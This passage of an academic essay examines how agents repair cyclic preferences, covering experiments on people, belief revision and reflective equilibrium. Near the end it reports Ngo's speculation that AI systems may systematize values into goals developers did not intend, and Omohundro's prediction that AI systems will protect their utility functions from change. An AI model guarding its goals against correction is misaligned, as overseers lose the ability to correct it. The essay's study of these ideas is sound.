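Related preferences may have to change together. When the diner comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan, Grüne-Yanoff favours the complete reversal, C ≻ B ≻ A, if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar. In his terms, the similarity defeats B ≻ C, so conservatism is no longer a reason to keep that preference.

The similarity between A and B supports only part of the complete reversal. She can put C above both restaurants by adopting C ≻ A ≻ B, which keeps A ≻ B and is one of her two smallest revisions. So in this case the similarity gives her a reason to choose between the two without requiring a larger change.

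A different new preference illustrates his point better. Suppose she comes to prefer C to B because she has tired of the kind of cooking that both A and B serve. The smallest revision is A ≻ C ≻ B, which reverses one preference. But her reason applies to A too, so she should probably adopt C ≻ A ≻ B, which reverses two. A defender of conservatism can accept this, since the same reason defeats A ≻ C. The diner then has to work out which preferences her reasons defeat before she counts changes, and the count can only help her choose among the remaining revisions.

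Another objection is that the smallest change may remove the preference that matters most. Suppose two cycles share only a preference for honest work over fraud, and their other preferences are about office furniture. Dropping the shared preference is the smallest repair, but almost anyone would rather drop two preferences about chairs. Weighting each preference by how much it matters avoids this result. Losing as little as possible of what matters is a far more plausible aim than losing as few preferences as possible, but the agent needs to know what matters before she can follow it.

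Conservatism can also protect bad values. Suppose a manager would rather humiliate a late employee than fine him, and rather fine him than talk to him, but would rather talk to him than humiliate him. If he holds the last preference least firmly, the smallest weighted repair removes the only decent preference of the three. A realist can say that better reasons defeat his other two preferences. A Humean can say this only if the manager has some other attitude that counts against them, such as a wish not to be cruel.

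The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related worry about beliefs, raised by Roger White. If a person treats her present convictions as the standard of truth, any change of mind looks like a mistake, so she should avoid evidence that might change her mind. By the same reasoning, the job-seeker should refuse to visit the office at B in case she comes to care more about interesting work. Grüne-Yanoff's principle doesn't require this, because it lets new reasons defeat old preferences, but she has to be willing to look for those reasons.

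Adopting one overriding goal doesn't solve the manager's problem either. He would have to choose the goal using his current values, and he might choose obedience.

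## What people and language models do when shown their inconsistencies

Leonard Savage is the best-known person to have repaired his own preferences after seeing that they conflicted. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave him two choices between lotteries, which Savage later described using 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
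| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred lottery 1 to 2 and lottery 4 to 3. But tickets 12–100 make no difference within either pair, and without them the two pairs are identical. His own sure-thing principle therefore required him to choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that the principle requires the two preferences to agree but doesn't determine which one is right, so he could reverse either one, and both repairs were equally small. Savage chose by asking himself whether he would trade a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found he wouldn't, so he reversed his preference for lottery 4.

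### Rules that people want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave 110 people, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, a similar opportunity. Participants first decided, for each of six abstract rules, whether to let the rule determine their choices between lotteries or to make those choices themselves. For example, if a participant accepted transitivity and chose lottery A over B and B over C, the rule would give her A instead of C. These decisions could affect participants' earnings.

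The participants then made 33 choices of their own, on problems that the experimenters had picked because earlier studies had found many violations. Finally, they saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Accepted it | Of these, broke it at least once | Changed choices to fit | Only dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
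|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Choose the same way each time | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If you take A from A, B and C, take A from A and B | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence (mixing both lotteries with a third changes nothing) | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
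| Branch independence (replacing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing) | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

The last three columns give shares of conflicts, not of people. Across all 468 conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47%, dropped only the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Accepting a rule didn't help them follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance.

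People might accept any rule that an experimenter shows them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Participants accepted only 11% of these opposite rules. When their choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they dropped the rule more often than they changed their choices.

The evidence is weaker for independence. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate. Those who did badly on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence, while those who did well were about equally likely to do either. Participants may therefore have made some of these changes out of deference to whatever rule was on the screen.

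In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People changed their choices to fit a rule significantly more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the rule about taking A from A, B and C. The researchers then tested the second rule on 451 new participants online. Those who had accepted and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. Participants in the original laboratory study had corrected about 71% of their violations of the same rule.

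The results favor transitivity, the rule that matters most for the job-seeker, but they rest on only 41 conflicts. Bayle and colleagues add that in two of the three transitivity tests one lottery was clearly better than the others, so those who broke the rule were probably not paying attention. Such slips are easy to correct. The job-seeker's cycle comes from a rule she applied carefully, so she might be much less willing to call it a mistake.

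### People who stand by their violations

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews earlier experiments, which gave mixed results. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon had business executives make choices and read arguments on both sides, then discussed five principles of decision theory with them for about half an hour. Most of their choices fitted the principles either at the start or after the discussion, but later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have swayed the executives. In 1969 Amos Tversky found that undergraduates who had made intransitive choices endorsed transitivity once he pointed out the inconsistency.

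Paul Slovic and Tversky had less success with the sure-thing principle in 1974. They gave 29 people written arguments instead of a discussion, and violations persisted. In a second experiment, participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, but most then chose as expected utility theory requires in Allais's problem. The first experiment was small and its choices were hypothetical, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger, paid replications since 2024 have also found that people often stand by their violations.

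Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the rules, because the absurd opposites made the rules look sensible and nothing on the screen suggested why someone might break them. Their modified version, run with 237 participants in Bonn, left out the opposites and let people revise all their choices under a rule together, whether or not those choices broke it. It also used lotteries in which people might want to break the rules to avoid regret.

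Acceptance of transitivity fell to 68%, and 28% of participants broke it. Across the four rules tested, Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify about a quarter of the cases as either mistakes or intentional violations. Of these, 30% were mistakes, where the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and 70% were intentional violations, where the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Among the transitivity cases, intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes.

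A simple case shows how regret can produce a cycle. Suppose a single random draw decides what each of three lotteries pays.

| Lottery | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €10 | €20 | €30 |
| Y | €20 | €30 | €10 |
| Z | €30 | €10 | €20 |

Someone who mainly wants to avoid finding out that she could have had €20 more will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Like Maurice with his holidays, she cares about what she turned down, so her cycle disappears if the description of each outcome includes the regret. The Bonn participants may therefore have been rejecting the description of the options as bare sums of money rather than transitivity.

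### How much people change

None of these results show that people choose the smallest repair. A person can remove a cycle of three choices by reversing two of them when one would be enough. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that people changed their choices to fit transitivity in 66% of conflicts, but not how many choices they changed or which ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose the lotteries to provoke violations, so they did not try to compare the original and revised choices in detail.

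The rule about taking A from A, B and C raises a similar question. Bayle and colleagues note that the original experiment compared a single choice between A and B with several larger menus containing the same two lotteries. Suppose a participant chose B over A, but took A from each of four larger menus. She could remove all four conflicts by changing her choice between A and B or by changing the other four. The experiment showed her each conflict separately, so she could easily miss the smaller repair. For their replication, Bayle and colleagues altered the lotteries so that each conflict was independent of the others. This made the revisions easier to interpret but meant the replication could not test whether people look for one change that resolves several conflicts.

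One participant did describe which choices they gave up. They had found these choices the hardest to make, and they switched all of them to what the rule would pick. A firmness ranking predicts this, but the evidence is only one person's comment.

Benjamin and colleagues tested people on cycles more directly. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, including a choice between each pair of five plans. The students made these pairwise choices under three descriptions of the plans, so each student could have up to three sets of cyclic choices. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the program prompted her to rank the plans involved but let her decline.

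The 237 students who took part in two sessions ranked the plans in 73% of 591 such cases. But they were asked for a new ranking, not a small edit. Half of the possible rankings of three plans reverse only one choice in the cycle, so a student who ranked them at random would make a smallest repair half the time. The study counts how many cycles remained, not how many choices each new ranking reversed.

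When students declined to rank the plans, they said 46% of the time that they didn't know which they preferred, 15% of the time that the plans were equally good, and 14% of the time that ranking them was too hard. Some of these cycles may therefore have come from missing preferences, since the students had to pick one plan from each pair even if they couldn't compare them. In that case, the natural repair is to drop a preference without reversing it, but the program offered only a full ranking or no change.

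The students also saw pairs of choices that differed only in how the program described them. When their choices conflicted, they revised them to agree 46% of the time. They changed only 2% of the choices that already agreed, so they weren't revising just because someone asked. Of those who revised, 46% said their first choice had been a mistake, while 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rules, but the difference matters for a theory of repair, because only the first suggests that the student uncovered a preference she already had.

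On average, the revisions favoured riskier investments. A statistical model of the choices suggests that the students' underlying attitude to risk stayed about the same, and that they made fewer errors in acting on it. If so, they were bringing stray choices into line with the rest, much as a smallest repair would. But the model assumes that each student has a coherent attitude to risk behind her errors, and the job-seeker's cycle puts that assumption in doubt.

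The students kept breaking the rule that having turned down a safe investment earlier shouldn't affect a later choice between two others. They broke it in 14% of the possible cases both at the start and at the end. People seem to care about the options they passed up, as they do when they feel regret.

### Whether the repairs last

The Ohio and Bonn experiments each lasted one session, so they couldn't measure this. Benjamin and colleagues invited some of their students back after two to four weeks.

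| Stage | Average number of cyclic sets of choices (maximum 3) |
|---|---|
| Start of first session | 1.1 |
| End of first session | 0.1 |
| Start of second session | 0.8 |
| End of second session | 0.2 |

Most of the improvement had disappeared by the second session. About four-fifths of the students now faced different sums of money, so most of the cycles were new. The students had repaired particular choices but not whatever was producing the cycles. The job-seeker would be in the same position if she reversed C ≻ A but kept her two-out-of-three rule.

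Among students who faced the same sums in both sessions, initial choices matched across sessions 73% of the time, and revised choices matched 78% of the time. Revision therefore made their choices slightly more stable, but more than a fifth of the revised choices still differed a few weeks later.

The study had no comparison group that made the same choices twice without being asked to reconsider them, so practice alone may explain some of the improvement between sessions. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants made similar choices over several rounds, and significantly fewer of them violated transitivity in the last round than in the first. They could also decline to choose, and the share who sometimes did so stayed the same throughout. Practice seems to have removed cycles without filling gaps in participants' preferences, as someone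 who accepts coherent extendability would hope.

### Language models

Researchers can measure how coherent a language model's choices are, train the model to choose differently, or show it its own conflicts and let it repair them. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did the first two in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between two outcomes described in words, and found that cycles were rarer in more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle.

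The models had to pick one outcome from each pair, so they could not report a gap. Models also tend to favour an option because of where it appears in the question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent.

They also trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This training changes a model's preferences to fit an outside standard, whether or not those preferences were coherent before. Neither experiment showed a model its own cycle and asked which preference it would give up, so neither tested repair by the model itself. A repair made during a conversation might not last beyond it unless the change was stored or reinforced by further training.

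## Whether repeated repairs settle, and where

A repair can also fail to last because the next repair undoes it, even if the options stay the same. Suppose the job-seeker starts a new search, receives four offers and holds six preferences:

W ≻ X, X ≻ Y, Y ≻ W, Z ≻ X, Y ≻ Z, W ≻ Z.

These contain three cycles: W ≻ X ≻ Y ≻ W, X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X, and W ≻ Z ≻ X ≻ Y ≻ W. All three include X ≻ Y, so reversing that one preference removes them all. She could easily miss this if she deals with one cycle at a time, because each preference in the first cycle looks equally easy to reverse.

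| First reversal | Second reversal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X ≻ Y | None needed | Y, W, Z, X |
| Y ≻ W | Y ≻ Z | W, Z, X, Y |
| W ≻ X | Z ≻ X | X, Y, W, Z |
| W ≻ X | X ≻ W | Her original six preferences |

Job X can therefore finish last, third or first. In the final row, she never finishes repairing. Reversing W ≻ X breaks the first cycle but creates a new one, Z ≻ X ≻ W ≻ Z. If she repairs that one by reversing X ≻ W, she restores the first cycle, and she can repeat these two edits forever, even though each is a smallest repair of the cycle it breaks.

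If she repeatedly picked one of the remaining three-job cycles at random and reversed one of its preferences at random, she would reach a consistent ranking after two edits on average. That ranking would be Y, W, Z, X only three times in eight. She could finish with any of 16 of the 24 possible rankings, and some of those reverse four of her six original preferences.

### Rules that prevent loops

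If she deletes preferences instead of reversing them, she can't loop, because nothing she deletes comes back. She makes at most six edits. But she may delete more than she needs to, as she could with the two cycles that shared A ≻ B.

She could instead reverse preferences, changing each pair at most once. This also limits her to six edits, but it can leave her stuck with a cycle. Suppose she reverses W ≻ X to break the first cycle, Y ≻ W to break the four-job cycle, and X ≻ Y to break the cycle with Z. She now holds X ≻ W, W ≻ Y and Y ≻ X, which is her first cycle in reverse, and she can't change any of these pairs again.

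To avoid this, she also has to refuse any reversal that would complete a cycle made only of reversed preferences. Some other reversal is always available. If none were, then for every preference in the current cycle that she hasn't yet reversed, a chain of reversed preferences would already lead from its better option to its worse one. Joining those chains to the preferences in the cycle that she has already reversed would give a cycle made only of reversed preferences, which the rule prevents.

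The third way is to find the smallest repair of all six preferences together. Each reversal that belongs to such a repair lowers the number still needed by one, so she can't loop. For long lists, finding the smallest repair is the NP-hard problem described earlier.

Even under the third rule, the order still matters when offers arrive at different times. Suppose W, X and Y come first. Any single reversal is a smallest repair, and she reverses W ≻ X, which gives X, Y, W. Then Z arrives, and she ranks it below Y and W but above X. The smallest repair of her current preferences is to reverse Z ≻ X, giving X, Y, W, Z. If she had kept a record of her original preferences and repaired all six from scratch, she would have reached Y, W, Z, X. Where X ends up therefore depends on whether she measures changes from her latest preferences or her original ones.

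### What belief revision says about repetition

Logicians have studied the same problem for beliefs. They usually model an agent who ranks possible worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When she learns p, she believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where p holds. Booth and Meyer (2011) explain in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* that AGM determines her new beliefs but not her new plausibility ranking, which she needs to process the next piece of news. (Haret and Wallner's irresolute model has a further difficulty, because a result can't serve as the next input if it can't be expressed as a single list of preferences.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief revision, one can extend AGM to repeated changes by using a single selection function for every belief set. But this adds no requirements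 on how successive changes relate to one another.

Darwiche and Pearl proposed four such requirements in 1997. Suppose the agent learns p and then q.

- If q implies p, her beliefs are the same as if she had learned only q.
- If q contradicts p, her beliefs are again the same as if she had learned only q.
- If learning only q would have led her to believe p, she believes p.
- If learning only q would not have led her to reject p, she does not reject p.

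Learning p must not change the order among the worlds where p is true (the p-worlds) or the order among the worlds where p is false. No p-world may fall relative to a world where p is false. These conditions leave open how far the p-worlds should rise, and three well-known methods raise them by different amounts.

Natural revision, also called minimal revision, moves only the most plausible p-worlds to the front and keeps the order of the rest. Lexicographic revision puts every p-world ahead of every other world. Restrained revision starts like natural revision but also uses p to break ties among the remaining worlds. Booth and Meyer show that, among the methods that meet the four requirements, natural revision changes the ranking least and lexicographic revision changes it most.

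The beliefs of someone looking for a flat can show how all three differ. She starts with no opinions about a flat, and an agent tells her that it is quiet, then that it has a garden, then that it is sunny. Finally, she learns from the building's plans that it can't both be quiet and have a garden.

| Method | Quiet? | Garden? | Sunny? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Yes | No | No opinion |
| Restrained | Yes | No | Yes |
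| Lexicographic | No | Yes | Yes |

Natural revision drops the belief that the flat is sunny, even though the plans have no bearing on it. The flat-hunter had raised only the worlds where the flat was quiet, had a garden and was sunny, so once those are ruled out, her ranking no longer reflects the report about sunshine. Natural revision had the same fault in the example of Fred, the red bird. Booth and Meyer therefore require that the agent not completely ignore the input before last. This excludes natural revision and leaves restrained revision as the most conservative method. With restrained revision, the flat-hunter still believes the flat is sunny, and she trusts the older report about noise over the newer one about the garden, whereas with lexicographic revision she trusts the newer one.

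### The same methods applied to preferences

These methods need only a ranking, so they work equally well with a ranking by preference. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) defines radical and conservative revision for desires as well as beliefs. Lexicographic revision is the same operation as van Benthem and Liu's radical upgrade.

Of the job-seeker's first three offers, A is well paid and near, B is well paid and interesting, and C is interesting and near. Suppose she now ranks them C, A, B. Over three evenings, friends persuade her that well-paid jobs are better, then that interesting ones are, then that near ones are.

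| Reason accepted | Lexicographic revision | Natural revision |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| Pay | A, B, C | A, C, B |
| Interest | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| Closeness | C, A, B | C, A, B |

Both methods return her to the ranking she started with, so she never settles if the conversations continue in the same order. Her preferences are transitive and complete throughout. Under lexicographic revision, she cycles through the rankings by pay, interest and closeness, in that order. Under natural revision, A and C keep changing places and B stays last, although it has as many good properties as the others. Restrained revision gives the same results here as natural revision because the rankings contain no ties for it to break.

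If the conversations stopped, her final ranking would depend on which friend spoke last. In *Iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2025) studies which states an agent could reach through some series of revisions. Lexicographic revision can reverse a ranking, but it can never make two things equal once one is above the other. Natural revision can also produce any strict ranking, if the agent is given reasons to move one option at a time to the top, starting with the option that should end up last. Each of these steps is as small as it could be, yet together they can reverse any strict ranking.

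### Methods that forget, and methods that find the truth

For beliefs, one can also ask whether repeated revisions lead to the truth. Belief revision theory is mainly about consistency, so this question belongs more to learning theory, which studies how reliably a method reaches true beliefs.

Suppose a coin is under the green cup, but a player thinks it is most likely under the red cup, then the blue, then the green. A friend who always tells the truth says, "You're wrong." With natural revision, the player moves blue to the front and leaves red second. When she hears that she is wrong again, she goes back to red, and she alternates between the two forever. With lexicographic revision, the first correction changes her order to blue, green, red and the second changes it to green, red, blue, so she finds the coin.

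Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets found failures of this kind. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that minimal revision may never settle when the inputs are about the agent's own beliefs, even if every input is true. The player's trouble is that she forgets what she has ruled out. *Iterated Belief Revision, Reliability, and Inductive Amnesia* (Kelly, 1999) reports a similar limitation. Methods that take minimal change strictly can't both remember the past and predict the future.

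Forgetting can also prevent an agent from settling on the truth when its inputs are ordinary observations. Baccini and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible worlds, which can be illustrated by a birdwatcher who wants to know whether an island has only ducks, only geese or both. She sees every kind of bird that lives there, again and again, but can never observe that a kind is missing. She succeeds if she eventually believes the truth and never changes her mind afterwards.

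An agent watches birds to learn whether an island has only ducks, only geese, or both. If she starts out thinking "both" at least as plausible as "only ducks", she can't learn that an island has only ducks, because every duck she sees also fits "both". The same is true of geese, so she has to start with "both" as the least plausible. But then, on an island with both, minimal revision makes her believe "only ducks" after seeing a duck and "only geese" after seeing a goose, and she never comes to believe "both". Conditioning, which permanently discards every world that conflicts with an observation, gives the right answer after one duck and one goose. Lexicographic revision also solves the problem. Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets prove in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* that, with a suitable starting order, either method can learn anything that any method can, provided the agent receives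 all the true data and nothing false.

Minimal revision does better when the agent can also observe absences. If the birdwatcher can establish that the island has no geese, and she starts by treating all possibilities as equally plausible, minimal revision leads her to the truth. Baccini and colleagues prove this for every problem with finitely many possibilities in which the opposite of every possible observation is also observable. They also prove it for any problem, even an infinite one, in which each possibility has some finite set of observations that fits it alone. The true world fits every observation, so it always remains among the most plausible, and each rival becomes less plausible than the true world once an observation rules it out.

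The starting order matters, though, and Baccini and colleagues work out exactly which orders succeed for finite problems. Roughly, each possibility must already be among the best explanations for some observation, and further observations must separate it from any rivals tied with it for that observation.

The guarantee also fails if some observations are wrong, even if later ones correct every error. Suppose the island has ducks and no geese. The birdwatcher first hears, wrongly, that there are geese and no ducks. She then hears that there are ducks, and from then on only that there are no geese. Minimal revision leaves her with no opinion about the ducks, because she received that correction while she still believed there were geese.

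### Which of these results need a truth

The results about success don't carry over to preferences unless there are facts that preferences can get right or wrong. In these results, an agent learns only if it reaches the true world, and the conditions on the data, such as "all and only true observations" or "every error is corrected", make sense only if there is a true world. A realist about value could try to use the results, but a Humean can use them only for the facts on which some preferences depend, such as how far away an office is.

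The failures carry over more easily. The examples of the job-seeker's three evenings and her loop with X and W never assumed that one job is really better, and her final ranking can depend on the order of events whether or not one is.

An option that satisfies every reason can formally take the place of the truth, because the proof about minimal revision uses only the fact that one world fits every input. Suppose the job-seeker had a fourth offer that was well paid, interesting and nearby. If she started out indifferent between all four, minimal revision would put that job alone at the top after three evenings, and it would stay there however long her friends kept talking. If she started with it ranked below C, A and B, in that order, minimal revision would never raise it, while lexicographic revision would have it at the top by the third evening. People with such an offer rarely need to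 repair their preferences, though. Each of her actual jobs lacks one of the three properties, so some reason always counts against whichever is at the top.

### Reflective equilibrium as repeated repair

Philosophers have their own method of repeated repair, called reflective equilibrium, which goes back to Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. A person looks for principles that fit her judgements, gives up some judgements that don't fit, and repeats this until nothing needs to change. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turns this method into a formal model that a computer can run.

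The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences and the logical relations between them. The agent has a set of commitments C, which may conflict with one another, and a theory T, a consistent set of principles. She scores each combination by

Z = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness,

where the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to one. Account measures how well the theory's consequences match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when fewer principles have more consequences. Faithfulness falls for every initial commitment that she has dropped or now denies, but she may add new commitments without penalty. She first picks the theory that scores best with her present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

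This process can't loop. The agent changes her theory or commitments only if the change raises the score, and a finite pool allows only finitely many combinations, so she has to stop. This works because the scoring never changes. In particular, faithfulness is always measured against her initial commitments, not those she held one step earlier. The job-seeker's third rule avoided loops in much the same way, by tracking how far all her preferences were from coherence.

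A repair process that always stops can still reach different end states. In one of the model's examples, one principle implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while another implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. An agent who starts out committed to sentences 3 to 7 has two equally good end states, one for each principle. These contradict each other, and a random draw decides which one the agent reaches.

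The job-seeker's original cycle gives the same result. Suppose her initial commitments are A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, and the pool contains these three sentences and three principles: rank by pay, rank by interest and rank by closeness. With the weights from Beisbart and colleagues' examples (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), each principle gives a final score of about 0.997, and nothing scores higher. The process picks one of the three principles at random in its first step and keeps it. It ends on a single criterion partly because of the weight on systematicity and the choice of principles in the pool.

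### How often different paths meet

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the process from 500 random sets of initial commitments on their seven-sentence example. In 95% of cases, it ended in a state with the highest possible score. In the other 5%, the agent stopped because changing only the theory or only the commitments would not raise the score, although changing both at once would have. When they kept the four original sets of commitments and varied the weights instead, the process reached the highest possible score in 88% of cases. Of these best states, 75% in the first test and 65% in the second were full equilibria, in which the commitments match the theory's consequences exactly.

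Later simulations with the same model used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, again about seven sentences, with two random starting points for each. Of the starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium, 77% led to exactly one. For the other 23%, the result depended on how the agent broke ties. When each starting point in a pair led to exactly one full equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only about 27% of cases.

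Reflection brought the pairs closer together. Only 7% of pairs had initial commitments that were consistent with each other, but 31% had final positions that were. Reflection also reduced the number of different views. For a typical set of arguments, about 870 different starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. Still, for every sentence in the pool, at least one of those equilibria accepted it and another rejected it.

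Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model and reached a less hopeful conclusion about groups. Every agent in the model is sure to reach an equilibrium, but getting a community to converge on a small number of equilibria is surprisingly hard, even under many constraints on how its members deliberate. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the first model numerically on a larger scale.

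Whether several possible end states are a problem depends on what justifies an end state. Beisbart and colleagues distinguish two answers. On the first, the process is only a means to the end state, so an agent who stops at a lower score has failed, and a better procedure would be worth finding. On the second, following the right process justifies the agent, so she may be justified whichever end state she reaches. They lean towards the first answer, but it doesn't help with ties, because both end states then have the highest score. As with the earlier lottery, the job-seeker could endorse the random draw, but it wouldn't show her that pay matters most.

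The model also differs greatly from ordinary reflection. It covers only seven sentences, and each added sentence roughly triples the number of possible positions. It counts all commitments equally, so it can't represent how firmly the agent holds each one, though Beisbart and colleagues say that weights would be easy to add. Nobody has settled how to set α₁, α₂ and α₃, and critics who call reflective equilibrium too conservative may be right for some values and wrong for others. Each step also requires the agent to search every possible theory or every possible set of commitments, whereas most people change a few things at a time. Beisbart and colleagues suggest a variant in which she changes at most one commitment per step, which would be closer to the way a cycle is repaired.

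For someone whose options keep changing, the most serious limit is that the proof that the process stops applies only to a fixed pool of sentences. A new job offer creates a new pool. The job-seeker can run the process again with the larger pool, but she then has to decide what her initial commitments are. She can use the preferences she held before any repair only if she kept a record of them. If she uses the preferences she held after the last repair, faithfulness protects the results of earlier coin tosses as much as anything she valued at the start.

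## Whether repeated repairs make values simpler

Some researchers expect an agent that keeps repairing inconsistencies in its preferences to end up with a few simple principles, or even just one. If they are right, the job-seeker's small edits will eventually give her the overriding goal she was trying to avoid.

### Value systematization

*Value systematization* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, is the most developed version of this idea. It describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. In Ngo's clearest example, someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, who cares mainly about maximising welfare because it covers many of those intuitions. Ngo compares this to the discovery that Newtonian mechanics is a special case of general relativity.

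Ngo thinks that an agent revising its values trades simplicity against conservatism (preserving the values and goals it already has), much as scientists trade simplicity against fit with the data. He thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity than about conservatism, because utilitarians have to accept many conclusions that other people reject. Conservatism in this sense is close to minimal change, so in Ngo's account minimal change limits simplification.

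Inconsistency matters because it gives the agent a reason to look for a broader principle. In a discussion of the essay, Ngo gives the example of people who think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley towards one person, wrong to push someone in front of it, and morally irrelevant whether one uses a lever or one's hands. These judgements conflict, as the job-seeker's three preferences do. A principle such as "maximise welfare" would resolve the conflict, but so would dropping any one of the three judgements. Someone who decides that using one's hands does matter, for example, resolves the conflict but has one more distinction to keep track of.

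Ngo calls the idea speculative and presents it mainly as a way AI systems might acquire goals their developers didn't intend. An earlier argument, in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, concerns only coherence. He predicts that self-improving AI systems will clarify their goals and remove their irrationalities. The simplest irrationality he describes is a circular preference among Memphis, New York and Chicago, which would keep a system driving from city to city. Competitors and natural selection penalise only the faults that someone is currently exploiting, but a system that can inspect itself has a reason to remove all its faults, if that doesn't take too many resources. His *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) adds that such systems will represent their goals as utility functions.

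### Coherence without simplicity

A utility function can be very complicated and still rank options consistently. One that weighs pay, interest, closeness and a hundred other things, with special rules for jobs by the sea, ranks jobs as consistently as one based on pay alone. All 3.6 million rankings of ten jobs are coherent. Omohundro also expects most systems to protect their utility functions from change, which would keep a complicated function complicated.

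A commenter on Ngo's essay objects that coherent agents have no reason to simplify their values. Suppose an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake and discovers that a simpler value, W, would have generated all three. It might use W as a shortcut when it has to plan quickly, but it would keep checking that W still served X, Y and Z. It would replace them with W only if it already wanted simplicity. Ngo replies that conflicting values often don't determine what an agent should do, and that agents will want to fix this.

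That is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the fix will be simple. Another commenter points out that when two rules clash, an agent can add a special case in which one takes priority. Chess players do something similar as they improve, adding more and more exceptions to their early principles.

Researchers who expect advanced AI to be coherent need not expect its values to be simple. In *Distributed vs centralized agents*, Ngo (2026) interprets Eliezer Yudkowsky's views on AI, but notes that Yudkowsky disagrees with Ngo's emphasis on compression.

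### How much a small repair can simplify

Mathematicians usually measure simplicity by the length of the shortest description, as Grünwald and Vitányi do in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. If the salaries are already known, "rank by pay" completely describes a ranking of a thousand jobs. A ranking with no pattern can only be described by listing the jobs in order.

Suppose an agent strictly prefers one option in every pair. With n options there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so she can record all her preferences in N bits, one for each pair. Now suppose a repair reverses k of them. Anyone who knows her new preferences and which pairs she reversed can recover the old ones by reversing those pairs again. Naming one pair takes log₂ N bits, which gives

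old description ≤ new description + k × log₂ N + a small overhead.

The overhead covers the value of k and the instructions for putting the two parts together. The repair can therefore shorten the description by at most about k × log₂ N bits. For ten options, N is 45 and log₂ 45 is about 5.5, so two reversals can save at most about 11 bits, or about 10 once we account for the fact that the order of the two pairs doesn't matter. Kozachinskiy and Vereshchagin (2026), in *Maximal Kolmogorov Complexity in a Hamming Ball*, prove the general version for bit strings, with an overhead that grows only logarithmically with the string's length.

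These figures are rough for short lists. Changing the programming language used to write descriptions can change their length by a constant amount, and Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* warns that this constant can matter a great deal when there is little data.

Even so, the bound rules out a sudden collapse into one principle. Picking out one of the 3.6 million rankings of ten options takes about 22 bits, so an agent who moves from a ranking with no pattern to a principle she can state in 2 bits has to reverse at least four preferences. A long series of repairs could still get her there, since ten repairs with two reversals each could in theory save 110 bits, more than her original preferences contained.

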